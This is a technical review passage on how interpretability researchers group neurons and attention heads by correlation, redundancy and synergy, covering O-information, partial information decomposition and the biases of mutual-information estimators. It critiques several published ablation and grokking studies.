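The missing control exists for a simpler grouping method. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped the neurons of image classifiers by the squared rank correlation between each pair's activity. Squaring puts neurons that always move in opposite directions in the same group as neurons that move together. They then used spectral clustering to divide the neurons into 16 or 32 groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. They also grouped neurons by the size of the weights connecting them, which requires no recordings.

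They split each group by layer, removed one part at a time (an operation they call lesioning), and measured the loss of accuracy on test images that they had not used for the correlations. For comparison, they removed 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Two numbers summarise the results for a network. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p, where p runs from 0.025 for a group that does more damage than all 19 random sets to 0.975 for one that does less than all of them. It is 0.98 on average if the groups are no different from random. The effect measure is the average of

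2x / (x + μ)

where x is the accuracy lost by removing the group and μ is the average loss for its random sets. It is 1 if the two are equal and higher if the group does more damage. In the table below, the clustering covered each network as a whole:

| Network and dataset | Fisher statistic, activity | Fisher statistic, weights | Effect measure, activity | Effect measure, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
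| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46 | 2.13 | 0.883 | 1.123 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.078 | 0.837 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.926 | 0.682 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 2.54 | 1.129 | 1.205 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 1.42 | 0.979 | 0.926 |

The Fisher statistic is above 0.98 in every case, but for groups based on activity, the effect measure is above 1 in only two of the five networks. These results are compatible because −ln p is 3.69 for a group at the top of its comparison and 0.03 for one at the bottom. If half of a network's groups did more damage than all their random sets and the other half did less, the Fisher statistic would be 1.86, even though the average group would rank no higher than a random one. Correlated groups therefore included more highly damaging groups than expected by chance, but the typical group was often no more important than a random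 set.

Hod and colleagues also found no consistent difference between groups based on recorded activity and groups based on weights alone, although they had expected that weights alone might give worse groups. This matters for a method whose appeal is that it takes little compute, because grouping by weights needs no recordings.

Hod and colleagues also checked whether removing a group hurt some classes much more than others, as Kerby and colleagues report for fours and nines. They measured the gap between the most and least affected classes. For groups based on activity, this gap was smaller on average than for random sets in all five networks, with effect measures between 0.54 and 0.98. Random sets can therefore also produce damage concentrated in a few classes. But Hod and colleagues computed their correlations over all classes at once, so clustering the images first, as Local CorEx does,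 might still find more specific groups.

The neurons in correlated groups did have something in common. The researchers generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible, and in most networks it excited the group more than an image generated the same way for a random set of neurons excited that set. In the CIFAR-10 network, the effect measure for groups based on activity was 1.33. Neurons with similar activity should be easy to excite together, so this result is better evidence of what the neurons detect than of how much the network relies on them.

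Hod and colleagues accept that their methods probably group redundant neurons together, but argue that redundancy does not fully explain the groups. They point out that correlations should detect redundancy more readily than weights do, yet groups based on correlations are not reliably more important than those based on weights. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should reduce redundancy, and report that many measures of importance rose. This second argument is unsafe because the paper prints identical figures, including standard errors, for these networks in the removal and image experiments, so at least one set must be a copying mistake.

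### Choosing what to ablate together

Grouping components by total correlation could produce a few very damaging groups among many harmless ones. Suppose a layer has two copies of a fair bit S, joined by OR so that the output equals S, and two copies of an independent bit N that nothing uses. Of the six possible pairs, only the two copies of S lower accuracy when zeroed together. Total correlation is one bit for the S pair, one bit for the N pair and zero for the other four. Testing only the correlated pairs reduces the number of tests from six to two and still finds the damaging pair, but total correlation can't be used to rank those two. If trained networks contain similar sets of copies, a correlated group will tend to hold either every copy of a signal that affects the output or every copy of one that doesn't. Zeroing a random set will usually leave some copies of each in place.

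Selecting groups by their total correlation can also bias the search towards redundancy. *Surveying the space of descriptions of a composite system with machine learning* (Murphy, Zhang and Bassett, 2024) gives an example with five binary variables, whose links favour agreement between some pairs and disagreement between others. The group of three with the highest total correlation was a chain whose neighbours tend to agree, and it was also the most redundant by O-information. The most synergistic group of three was a triangle whose links could not all be satisfied at once. High total correlation doesn't guarantee redundancy, since two independent bits and their XOR are purely synergistic and have one bit of total correlation. But a search that keeps only the highest values can easily miss such groups.

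A researcher can tell which kind of group it is by ablating all its members, then restoring them one at a time. For a group of 16 neurons, that takes 17 ablations per prompt. If removing the whole group does no more damage than removing random sets matched by size and layer, its total correlation reflects a dependence that the network doesn't particularly rely on, at least while other components can compensate. If the damage is large and restoring any single member repairs it, as with the copies of S, the members are interchangeable. If restoring one member repairs little, the network depends on several of them together. For example, with both XOR inputs zeroed, restoring either one leaves accuracy at 50%, though a search based on total correlation within the pair would never have selected it.

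## Redundancy and synergy among neurons

Total correlation can be the same for groups that work in opposite ways. It is one bit for two independent fair bits and their XOR, and also for two copies of a fair bit with an unrelated third bit. Either copy can replace the other, whereas no single bit in the XOR group provides any information about another. Ablating and restoring members would distinguish the two groups, but this requires extra runs for every group tested. Researchers have therefore looked for a score that can distinguish them using only recorded activity.

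### Dual total correlation and O-information

Dual total correlation, which Te Sun Han introduced in 1978, is the joint entropy of a group minus the part that belongs to single components:

DTC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about one component that remains for someone who knows all the others. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, subtract this measure from total correlation to get the O-information:

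Ω = TC − DTC

They call a group redundancy-dominated if Ω is positive and synergy-dominated if it is negative. For two components and a label Y, the values in bits are:

| Group | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | TC | DTC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ are copies of Y | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| X₁ and X₂ are independent and Y is their XOR | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In both groups, any two of the variables determine the third, so nothing belongs to a single variable and DTC equals the joint entropy.

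O-information is zero for any two variables, so a pair of components needs a third variable, usually the label. For a pair with a label it reduces to

Ω(X₁, X₂, Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y)

which is positive if the components' separate contributions overlap and negative if the pair reveals more than the two contributions added together. This is also the amount of total correlation that CorEx would remove from the pair with Y as the factor.

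For n binary variables, Ω lies between −(n − 2) and n − 2. Rosas and colleagues prove that only n copies of a fair bit reach the upper bound, and only n − 1 independent fair bits with their XOR reach the lower bound.

In larger groups, a high value need not have anything to do with the label. Six copies of a fair bit that is unrelated to Y have an O-information of 4 bits, and adding Y to the group leaves it at 4. Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information*, isolate the label's part by computing how much Ω changes when Y joins a group of n components:

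change in Ω = Σ I(Y; group without Xⱼ) − (n − 1) × I(Y; whole group)

This change is zero for the six unrelated copies. It equals Ω for a single pair, because the pair alone has an O-information of zero.

### How redundancy and synergy cancel

Suppose S, P and Q are independent fair bits, and each of two components takes four values, enough to carry two bits. X₁ carries S and P, while X₂ carries S and Q. The answer Y also has two parts, S and the XOR of P and Q. Each component reveals S on its own, so that bit is redundant, and only the two together reveal the XOR, so that bit is synergistic. Each component has one bit of mutual information with Y and the pair has two, which gives

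Ω = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0

Suppose instead that X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y lists both of them. Each component again has one bit of mutual information with Y and the pair has two, so Ω is again zero, although here each component seems to contribute something of its own. Rosas and colleagues call the first kind of zero "destructive interference" and suggest computing Ω for parts of the system to detect it. That works if some components are redundant and others are synergistic, but not if the same two components are both redundant and synergistic.

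### Partial information decomposition

To keep the two quantities apart, Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, review what has become of it. PID starts from several sources, here two components, and a target Y. It splits their information about Y into a redundant part R, a part U₁ or U₂ that is unique to each source, and a synergistic part S:

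I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives R − S, which is the O-information of the triple. Mutual information therefore determines the difference between redundancy and synergy, but not the size of either. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that there are three equations and four unknowns. In both examples of cancellation, the equations allow any R from 0 to 1 bit, with S equal to R and each unique part equal to 1 − R. The intended reading of the first example corresponds to R = 1, and that of the second corresponds to R = 0.

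A fourth equation has to come from a definition, usually of redundancy. Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, builds on the KL divergences that Amjad and colleagues computed for each neuron and class. For each class it takes the smaller of the two neurons' divergences, and then it averages over the classes. A later measure, minimum mutual information (MMI), averages first and takes the smaller of the two results:

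R = min[ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) ]

The order matters if the neurons are informative about different classes. Suppose there are three equally common classes, one neuron is on only for the first, and another is on only for the second. Each has 0.918 bits of mutual information with the class, so MMI gives 0.918 bits of redundancy. But the first neuron has a divergence of 1.585 bits for its own class and 0.585 bits for the other two, and the second neuron likewise. The smaller value is 0.585 bits for every class, so that is the redundancy under I_min. The rest follows from the equations:

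| | I_min | MMI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.585 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Unique to each neuron | 0.333 bits | 0 bits |
| Synergy | 0.333 bits | 0.667 bits |

Both columns add up to the full 1.585 bits and have the same difference between redundancy and synergy. But under MMI the synergy is twice as large as in the other column, and neither neuron has any unique information, even though each is the only one to recognise its class.

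In the earlier example, where Y lists two independent bits, both measures find one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, a controversial result. Harder and colleagues objected that independent bits have nothing in common to be redundant. One defence of the measures is that Y no longer looks like a pair of copies if its four values are renamed A, B, C and D. Most researchers accept that renaming values shouldn't change an information measure. Liardi and colleagues point out that a measure with this property cannot depend on the mechanism that produced the data, since different mechanisms can produce the same distribution.

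Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition (PID) and find no consensus. Some of the properties that researchers want from a redundancy measure contradict one another, so no measure can have them all. The number of parts in the decomposition also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 7,579 with five. In practice, researchers compute PID on pairs of neurons and average the results, or use O-information, which gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy.

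### Synergistic groups in a digit classifier

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, trained 20 MNIST classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and computed the O-information of groups of neurons together with the digit label on the test images. In each layer, they counted the group with the lowest value as the most synergistic and the group with the highest as the most redundant. A layer of 20 neurons has 38,760 groups of six, few enough to try them all. To build larger groups, they repeatedly added the neuron that most improved the score of the best group so far. This greedy search could miss a group of eight neurons whose XOR gives the answer, for example, because no smaller part of such a group shows any synergy.

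The first layer was mostly redundant, while synergy dominated the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the first layer detects general features shared by many classes, such as edges, while the last is specialised for the decision. They see this as conflicting with the work of Amjad and colleagues, who had found the later layers redundant. They conclude that scoring neurons one at a time cannot reveal synergy. However, Amjad and colleagues had inferred redundancy from ablation, in layers of 100 to 500 neurons, and a layer of 20 has much less room for duplicates. The search also picks out the extreme groups, and a layer can contain one very synergistic group even when most of its neurons duplicate one another.

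The entropy estimator also affects what "synergy" means here. The method rescales each variable to a normal distribution and, like Linear CorEx, cannot detect an XOR. It can, however, find synergy between neurons whose contributions simply add up. Suppose the target is the sum of two neurons and some noise, all independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Each neuron has 0.292 bits of mutual information with the target and the two together have 0.792 bits, so Ω is −0.208 bits. The neurons count as synergistic because knowing one removes variation that obscures the other, even though ablating one leaves the other's contribution intact.

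To test whether synergistic neurons matter, Clauw and colleagues reset the weights of the most synergistic group of neurons in each layer to their values before training, then retrained only those neurons. The resulting networks lost less accuracy than networks in which random neurons, or the neurons with the highest individual mutual information, were reset and retrained. Choosing neurons by individual mutual information worked about as well as choosing them at random.

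Clauw and colleagues preferred retraining to plain ablation because removing neurons puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, which may itself lower accuracy. The concern is legitimate, but retraining is weaker evidence of influence because it shows that a group can learn the task, not that the original network relied on it. For example, ablating the copy of Y that no later component uses changes nothing, yet if training can adjust its outgoing connections, the copy can soon drive the output with 100% accuracy. Mean ablation and matched random sets reduce the problem of unfamiliar states without changing the network's weights.

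The choice of comparison groups also favoured the synergistic groups. Neurons that score highest individually may all carry the same information, so a group that avoids duplicates should outperform them whether or not it is synergistic. A fairer comparison would be with the group that has the most joint information about the label. Stramaglia and colleagues explain that this group may not be the most synergistic one, because a neuron can add to the joint information by contributing something unique, which doesn't lower the O-information. They searched for synergistic groups among 169 channels of neural activity in a monkey that was judging the direction of moving dots. As the groups grew, neurons that carried no information about the decision by themselves became common in them. A ranking of single neurons would have left these neurons out, but the recordings can't show whether the monkey's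 decisions depended on them.

### Synergy, dropout and lesions

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that removed neurons without retraining. The 2022 preprint of the work sets out the formulas. The simplest networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons and took two input bits. Each network learned to output either the first bit (COPY) or the exclusive or of both (XOR).

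The sources in their PID were two neurons of one layer, and the target was the joint activity of the whole next layer, not the correct answer. They sorted activity into three bins, computed redundancy and synergy for every pair, and divided both by the pair's mutual information with the target. A neuron's synergy score was its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer. They ran the analysis with both I_min and MMI and got consistent results, with slightly higher synergy under MMI. This direction is expected because MMI never gives less redundancy than I_min, and the difference R − S is the same under both measures.

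Dropout raised redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. This is consistent with the higher total correlation Kerby and colleagues found with dropout, and indicates that the extra dependence involves information also present in the next layer.

Proca and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic neurons first hurt performance more, especially on XOR. In COPY networks trained with dropout, performance held up until more than half of the neurons were removed. XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons even when trained with dropout.

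This is better evidence of influence than retraining, but it doesn't show that synergy was the reason. A neuron that never changes has no synergy with any partner, so inactive neurons rank at the bottom, and setting their outputs to zero has no effect if those outputs are always zero anyway. Ten neurons are more than either task needs, so some were probably inactive. Entropy would have found them just as well, as with the idle neurons in the CIFAR-10 networks.

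The choice of target causes a second difficulty. Suppose two neurons carry independent bits and the target is the next layer, which preserves both. This is the disputed example in which Y lists two bits, and both I_min and MMI assign it one bit of synergy. Yet removing either neuron loses a bit that only that neuron carried, which most people would call unique information. Repeating the analysis with the other measure doesn't help, because I_min and MMI agree on this case.

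Proca and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the damage but do not choose among them. Synergistic neurons may together encode more information than other neurons do individually, the task may need that information to combine its inputs, or the information may be easier to disrupt because it depends on several neurons at once. Comparing neurons with equal mutual information but different synergy would help rule out the first explanation.

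They also measured synergy in recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one time step to the next. The networks learned pairs of tasks, and each task was to judge which of two signals was stronger. When the two tasks used different sets of inputs, networks that learned both together were more accurate and had more synergy than networks that learned one after the other and partly forgot the first. When the tasks used the same inputs, it made little difference whether networks learned them together or in sequence. Synergy is thus associated with the ability to handle several sources of input, but these comparisons involve no lesions, so they don't show that the ability depends on synergy.

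### Synergy during delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training examples early but only much later begin to answer new examples correctly, a pattern called grokking. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tracked O-information during such training. Their networks had 250 hidden neurons and learned to add two numbers modulo 97 from 40% of the data. The researchers merged the neurons into ten clusters with similar activity and computed O-information for every combination of clusters at each stage. This time they left the label out, so it measured only the neurons' dependence on one another.

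With a moderate penalty on large weights, synergy peaked before the network generalised, then fell while redundancy and test accuracy rose. Networks trained with a much heavier penalty showed lower synergy and never generalised. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak may predict grokking, but say that this needs more models and statistical tests. A very heavy penalty may also stop a network from learning much at all, which could itself keep synergy low.

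Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic clusters on their own, with all other neurons set to zero. With the moderate penalty, these sub-networks generalised in fewer passes through the data than the full network. But the neurons outside these clusters did not do much worse when trained the same way. This test has the same weakness as their earlier retraining test, and they call the evidence for a causal role preliminary.

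*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* reports a change in the opposite direction. This 2025 study measured O-information among the class output scores of a tensor network, a model built from a chain of small arrays, a form borrowed from quantum physics. On images of clothing, O-information was strongly negative early in training and rose sharply at about the time the model grokked. On a second dataset, where the model generalised poorly, the scores stayed synergistic. Output scores and hidden neurons can behave differently, so the two studies need not conflict.

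Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is an abrupt shift from redundancy to synergy at the moment a network generalises, and they cite the runs on modular addition as partial support. The early rise in synergy fits this conjecture, but the later fall does not, because it happened while test accuracy was still improving.

### Whether synergistic neurons are fragile

Proca and colleagues connect synergy with fragility and redundancy with robustness, and Riedl and Rosas restate the argument in general terms. Redundant information survives the loss of a component because another component also has it. Synergistic information depends on several components at once, so losing any of them can destroy it. Part of this argument follows from the definitions of redundancy and synergy.

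Suppose every path from the input to the output goes through X₁ or X₂. The output then contains at most I(X₁, X₂; Y) bits about the answer. If a researcher replaces X₁ with a constant, the output depends only on X₂ and contains at most I(X₂; Y) bits. The ceiling has fallen by

I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₂; Y) = U₁ + S

The left side contains only mutual information, so the size of the fall doesn't depend on how anyone defines redundancy. Removing a component eliminates both its unique information and the synergistic information, while redundant information doesn't appear in the formula. Synergy counts toward the fall for both components, because the same bits disappear whichever of the two the researcher removes.

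But the ceiling is only an upper limit on how well the network can do without X₁, and whether the output reaches it depends on how later components use the two. Four circuits with one-bit components show how much this matters. In the last circuit, the output comes from a separate copy of Y, so the assumption about paths fails.

| Circuit | Ω with Y | Accuracy after zeroing one component | Accuracy after resampling one |
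|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Y joined by OR | +1 bit | 100% | 75% |
| Copies of Y joined by AND | +1 bit | 50% | 75% |
| Independent bits whose XOR is the output | −1 bit | 50% | 50% |
| Independent bits whose XOR is Y, which nothing uses | −1 bit | 100% | 100% |

The AND circuit turns its output on only if both copies are on, so zeroing one copy keeps the output off whatever the value of Y. The remaining copy still carries all the information about Y, but the output no longer depends on it. When intact, the OR and AND circuits produce identical recordings, because both copies and the output always equal Y, so no PID measure could distinguish the two circuits.

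The claim that synergistic components are fragile therefore also requires that the network uses the group and has no other route to the same information. Ablating the whole group partly tests this. If the ablation does no harm, either the network does not use the group or something else can replace it, and losing one member is unlikely to matter. The claim that redundant components are expendable requires the stronger assumption that later components still work properly when only one of the copies is normal. No score computed from the intact network's activity can establish this, because all the copies are present in every recording.

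Dropout encourages a network to store information in several places and trains later layers to work when some of their inputs are missing, both of which robustness requires. The resistance to lesions that Proca and colleagues observed could come from either effect, so it doesn't show that redundancy alone makes a neuron expendable. A better test would use a network that became redundant without dropout, such as one with many more neurons than its task needs.

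Riedl and Rosas still cite the experiments of Proca and colleagues for the claim that tasks that combine inputs depend on synergistic neurons. The larger lesion study they describe covers attention heads and expert modules in language models, and it measures synergy over time as the model processes text. Other researchers avoid the question of how the network uses a group of components by defining synergy through the effect of ablating its members together.

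## Estimating information from activations

In the toy circuits, every probability was given, so the entropies were exact. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate entropies from a limited number of recordings, and most activations are continuous. Both facts affect the scores used to rank components, sometimes enough to change the ranking.

### When the true value is infinite

Suppose a neuron's activity h is a smooth, strictly increasing function of a continuous input X. The mutual information between X and h is H(h) − H(h | X). The entropy of a continuous variable falls without limit as its distribution narrows, and h has only one possible value once X is known, so H(h | X) is −∞ and the mutual information is infinite. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that published values of mutual information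 for such networks depend on assumptions made only for the analysis.

If the inputs are n equally common examples, the information is finite but no more useful. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that with tanh or sigmoid neurons, the information equals log n for almost any weights, trained or untrained.

Mutual information with a class label cannot exceed the label's entropy, but mutual information between components can be infinite. Two neurons that copy the same continuous value share infinitely many bits. The two copies in the OR circuit share one bit only because each is either on or off.

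Binning makes the value finite, but the result depends on the bins. Take two neurons that compute tanh(wX), one with w = 1 and the other with w = 10, where X has a standard normal distribution. Each determines X exactly, so both have infinite mutual information with it. After binning, these are the values:

| Bins | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 equal bins of activity from −1 to 1 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
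| 4 equal bins of activity | 1.98 bits | 1.26 bits |
| 8 equal bins of activity | 2.97 bits | 1.51 bits |
| Bins of width 1 in wX, before the tanh | 2.10 bits | 5.37 bits |

The first neuron scores higher when activity is divided into four or eight bins, but the second scores higher when net input is divided instead. This is because the second neuron's activity is nearly always close to −1 or 1, where only very narrow bins can separate the values.

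Saxe and colleagues tried both kinds of binning when examining a claim that networks first gain information about their inputs during training and later lose some of it. A tanh network showed the loss when they divided its activity into 30 equal bins, but not when they based the bins on net input. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, studied quantised networks, whose activity has a limited number of possible values, so they could compute the information exactly without choosing bins. They concluded that the original findings were not artefacts of binning.

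Using very few bins doesn't solve the problem for whole layers. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron of an MNIST classifier only two bins, and the estimate for every layer stayed near ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats (about 13.3 bits), throughout training. This happened because nearly every one of the 10,000 images produced its own pattern of binned activations.

### Estimators and their assumptions

The plug-in estimator sorts activity into bins, counts how often each bin occurs, and uses the observed frequencies as the probabilities in the formula. It assumes that differences within a bin don't matter and that each bin has enough recordings. Amjad and colleagues could rely on simple counts because, with one bit per neuron and ten classes, each neuron has only 20 combinations of activity and class.

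Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replace fixed bins with neighbourhoods that shrink where recordings are dense. For each recording, the method finds the k-th nearest other recording, taking the larger of the differences in x and y as the distance. It then counts how many recordings lie within that distance on x alone (n_x) and on y alone (n_y). Apart from a correction for small counts, the estimate is the average of

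log₂ [k × N / (n_x × n_y)]

for N recordings. If x and y are independent, the share of recordings close on both should be about the product of the two separate shares. With N = 1,000, k = 5, n_x = 100 and n_y = 50, the term is zero. If n_x and n_y are both 25, it is 3 bits, because five recordings are close on both where independence predicts fewer than one.

The method assumes that the density is constant within each neighbourhood. This assumption is less accurate when dependence is strong, because the recordings then lie along a thin line and most of the neighbourhood is empty. The assumption fails for ReLU neurons that are exactly zero on many inputs. Kraskov and colleagues found no systematic error for independent variables in any distribution they tried, but they could not prove that this always holds. A version for more than two variables estimates total correlation.

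For two components, the Gaussian formula for total correlation needs only their correlation r:

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

The Gaussian estimate gives 0.21 bits for r = 0.5, 1.20 bits for r = 0.9 and 2.83 bits for r = 0.99. It needs relatively little data, but it assumes that the joint distribution is Gaussian. The Gaussian-copula version replaces each component's values with their ranks and maps the ranks onto a bell curve. Increasing transformations leave ranks unchanged, so the two tanh neurons above would get identical scores. This version still assumes that the rescaled variables are jointly Gaussian. Clauw and colleagues used it for O-information.

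Neural estimators train a second network to distinguish real pairs (x, y) from pairs whose members come from different recordings. MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a function f to maximise

average of f over real pairs − ln [average of e^f over mismatched pairs]

With exact averages, this is at most the mutual information in nats. InfoNCE, which Murphy and colleagues used in their search for groups with extreme O-information, trains a model to pick the true partner of a given x from B candidates. Its estimate is ln B minus the average loss. The loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed ln B, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

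Both methods assume that the second network is flexible enough and well trained, because a poor one gives too low a value. If it does better on some components than on others, that difference affects the ranking. O-information adds some information terms and subtracts others, so replacing each term with a lower bound gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the total.

### Bias and the limits of a sample

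Sampling error usually biases plug-in estimates of mutual information upwards. For example, if two independent fair bits are recorded together twice, there is a one in four chance that both differ between the recordings. The bits then appear perfectly dependent, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero.

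For a component unrelated to the label, the average error in larger samples is approximately

(number of bins − 1) × (number of classes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With ten classes and 1,000 recordings, the upward error is 0.006 bits for two bins and about 0.19 bits for 30. But for two identical components, the estimate equals the plug-in entropy of either one, which tends to be too low.

The same error can create apparent synergy. Suppose two unrelated neurons carry no information about the label, alone or together, and each has five bins, with the same ten classes and 1,000 recordings. The estimate of each neuron's information about the label is too high by about 0.03 bits, but the estimate for the pair is too high by 0.16 bits because the pair has 25 combinations of bins. The neurons' estimated O-information with the label therefore averages about −0.10 bits.

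Better estimators can reduce these errors, but without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can guarantee from a small sample that the mutual information is large. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that, for every distribution, returns a value no greater than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. They prove that with N ≥ 50 samples, such a method will almost always return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 23.4 nats (33.8 bits) for 10,000 samples.

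A similar result for the KL divergence has a tighter limit of ln N. For any distributions P and Q, let Q′ be the mixture made by replacing a share 1/N of Q with P. The divergence D(P ‖ Q′) is at most ln N, because Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it. At least a quarter of the samples of size N from Q′ contain nothing drawn from P, so they are indistinguishable from samples from Q. A method that must almost never overstate the divergence for Q′ therefore can't give a value above ln N for Q, however large the true divergence is. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates this limit in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the information, so guaranteeing 20 bits would require about a million samples.

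McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. MINE's second term averages an exponential, and events too rare to appear in the sample can dominate that average.

This limit matters for layers and large groups of components, but it doesn't prevent researchers from scoring one component against ten classes, where the maximum is 3.3 bits. Assumptions can remove the limit. Kerby and colleagues assumed a Gaussian model and obtained total correlations as high as 162 from part of the MNIST test set, but such a figure is only as reliable as the model.

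### The cost of measuring groups

A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and about 41 billion groups of four. At a millisecond per group, the triples would take 46 hours and the groups of four about 16 months.

Estimating information takes far more data as the number of units grows. Ten binary units have 1,024 possible patterns, 20 have 1,048,576, and 30 have over a billion. With 10,000 recordings, at least 99% of the patterns of 20 units never appear. Goldfeld and colleagues studied a network with at most ten neurons in each hidden layer, adding noise so that the information would depend on what the network had learned. By their theorem, keeping the error within about 0.8 nats would take four billion samples, but they found that four million were enough in practice.

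The most common shortcut is to score every pair and average each component's scores. Riedl and Rosas point out that pairwise scores can detect synergy only between two components. If Y is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1, any two of the bits together carry no information about Y, so all the pairwise scores are zero. Averaging also hides strong synergy that a component has with only a few others. A head that has one bit of synergy with one partner and none with the other 998 would average about 0.001 bits.

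Sampling groups at random estimates the average group well but is poor at finding exceptional ones. A sample of a million random triples from 1,000 heads has a 0.6% chance of including any particular triple.

Greedy search needs far fewer calculations, since extending a pair of heads to a triple means trying only 998 candidates, but it can miss groups like the three bits above. Murphy and colleagues use gradient descent instead. In a test on 4 × 4 sudoku boards, they looked for the most synergistic and most redundant ways to record partial information about each square. There are more than 10¹⁸ possibilities, but a search took a few minutes and found values far outside the range that random choices produced. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

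### Attention heads at the sampling ceiling

Large samples of text don't necessarily prevent these problems, because there may be far fewer recordings than possible values. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats attention heads as players in a cooperative game and sets the value of each group of heads to its joint entropy. The "dividend" of a group is the part of its value that smaller groups don't account for. With the signs used in the study, the dividend of a pair is its mutual information, and a negative dividend for a triple indicates redundancy.

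Bouchaffra ran language models on 500 examples from GSM8K and reduced each head's attention to a discrete symbol, based on which position received the most weight. The entropies are plug-in estimates. In the first layer of BERT, nearly all pairs had a dividend of about 6.215, with occasional values such as 6.204. In the first layer of GPT-2, pairs ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2, and the triple of heads 0, 1 and 2 had a dividend of −5.403. Every triple he computed had a negative dividend, which he interprets as evidence of redundancy among the heads.

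The natural logarithm of 500 is 6.2146. If a head produces a different symbol for each of the 500 examples, its plug-in entropy is exactly ln 500 nats. So is the joint entropy of any group that includes it, since 500 examples can't produce more than 500 combinations. The mutual information of two such heads is

ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = 6.215

Two lists of random serial numbers, with no repeats and no relation to each other, would have the same score.

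This explanation also accounts for the other values. If one head gives the same symbol to both examples in each of four separate pairs, its entropy falls by 4 × (2/500) × ln 2 = 0.011 nats, to 6.204. In GPT-2, head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. If that entropy is 5.403 and all the joint entropies are at the ceiling, pairs that include head 1 score 5.403, other pairs score 6.215, and the triple scores −5.403. More generally, when the joint entropies are at the ceiling, a triple's score is negative whenever its three separate entropies add up to more than 2 ln 500, so three lists of random serial numbers would also count as redundant.

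The ceiling would also affect the ranking. Bouchaffra scores a head by its own entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with the other heads in its layer. With 12 heads per layer and every joint entropy at ln 500, the score simplifies to

6 × (the head's own entropy) + a constant for the layer

so it would rank heads by their individual entropy alone. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal, although random removal was sometimes better when it took out 12% of heads or fewer. The ranking may therefore have some practical value, but this would be evidence for entropy as a score, not for dependence between heads.

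The published description leaves it unclear whether the values are at the ceiling. The derivation uses natural logarithms, but Bouchaffra doesn't state the units of the results. If they were in bits, the ceiling would be 8.97 and the match with ln 500 would be a coincidence. Bouchaffra also defines the symbol as a single position in one passage and as a sequence of positions in another. A sequence would almost always be unique to its example, but a single position could take 500 different values only in texts at least 500 positions long, which is unlikely for school mathematics problems. Still, several values agree to three decimal places, so a ceiling is by far the more likely explanation. Counting the distinct symbols that each head produced would show whether it is correct.

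### Wrong values and wrong orders

An estimator can give the wrong values and still rank components correctly. If every neuron fills all 30 bins and each estimate is about 0.19 bits too high, the ranking doesn't change. Similarly, Goldfeld and colleagues found that in their noisy networks, the entropy of binned activity differed from the mutual information with the input, but the two rose and fell together during training.

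The ranking of components becomes less reliable if the bias differs between them. With 1,000 recordings and ten classes, suppose neuron A uses two bins and has 0.10 bits of mutual information with the label, while neuron B uses 30 bins and has none. The estimates will average about 0.11 bits for A and 0.19 bits for B, so B will usually rank first.

Comparing the rankings from two halves of the data, as Huang did for ablation effects, detects random error but not bias. The upward error for both neurons is roughly twice as large in each half as in the full data, so B still ranks above A in both halves.

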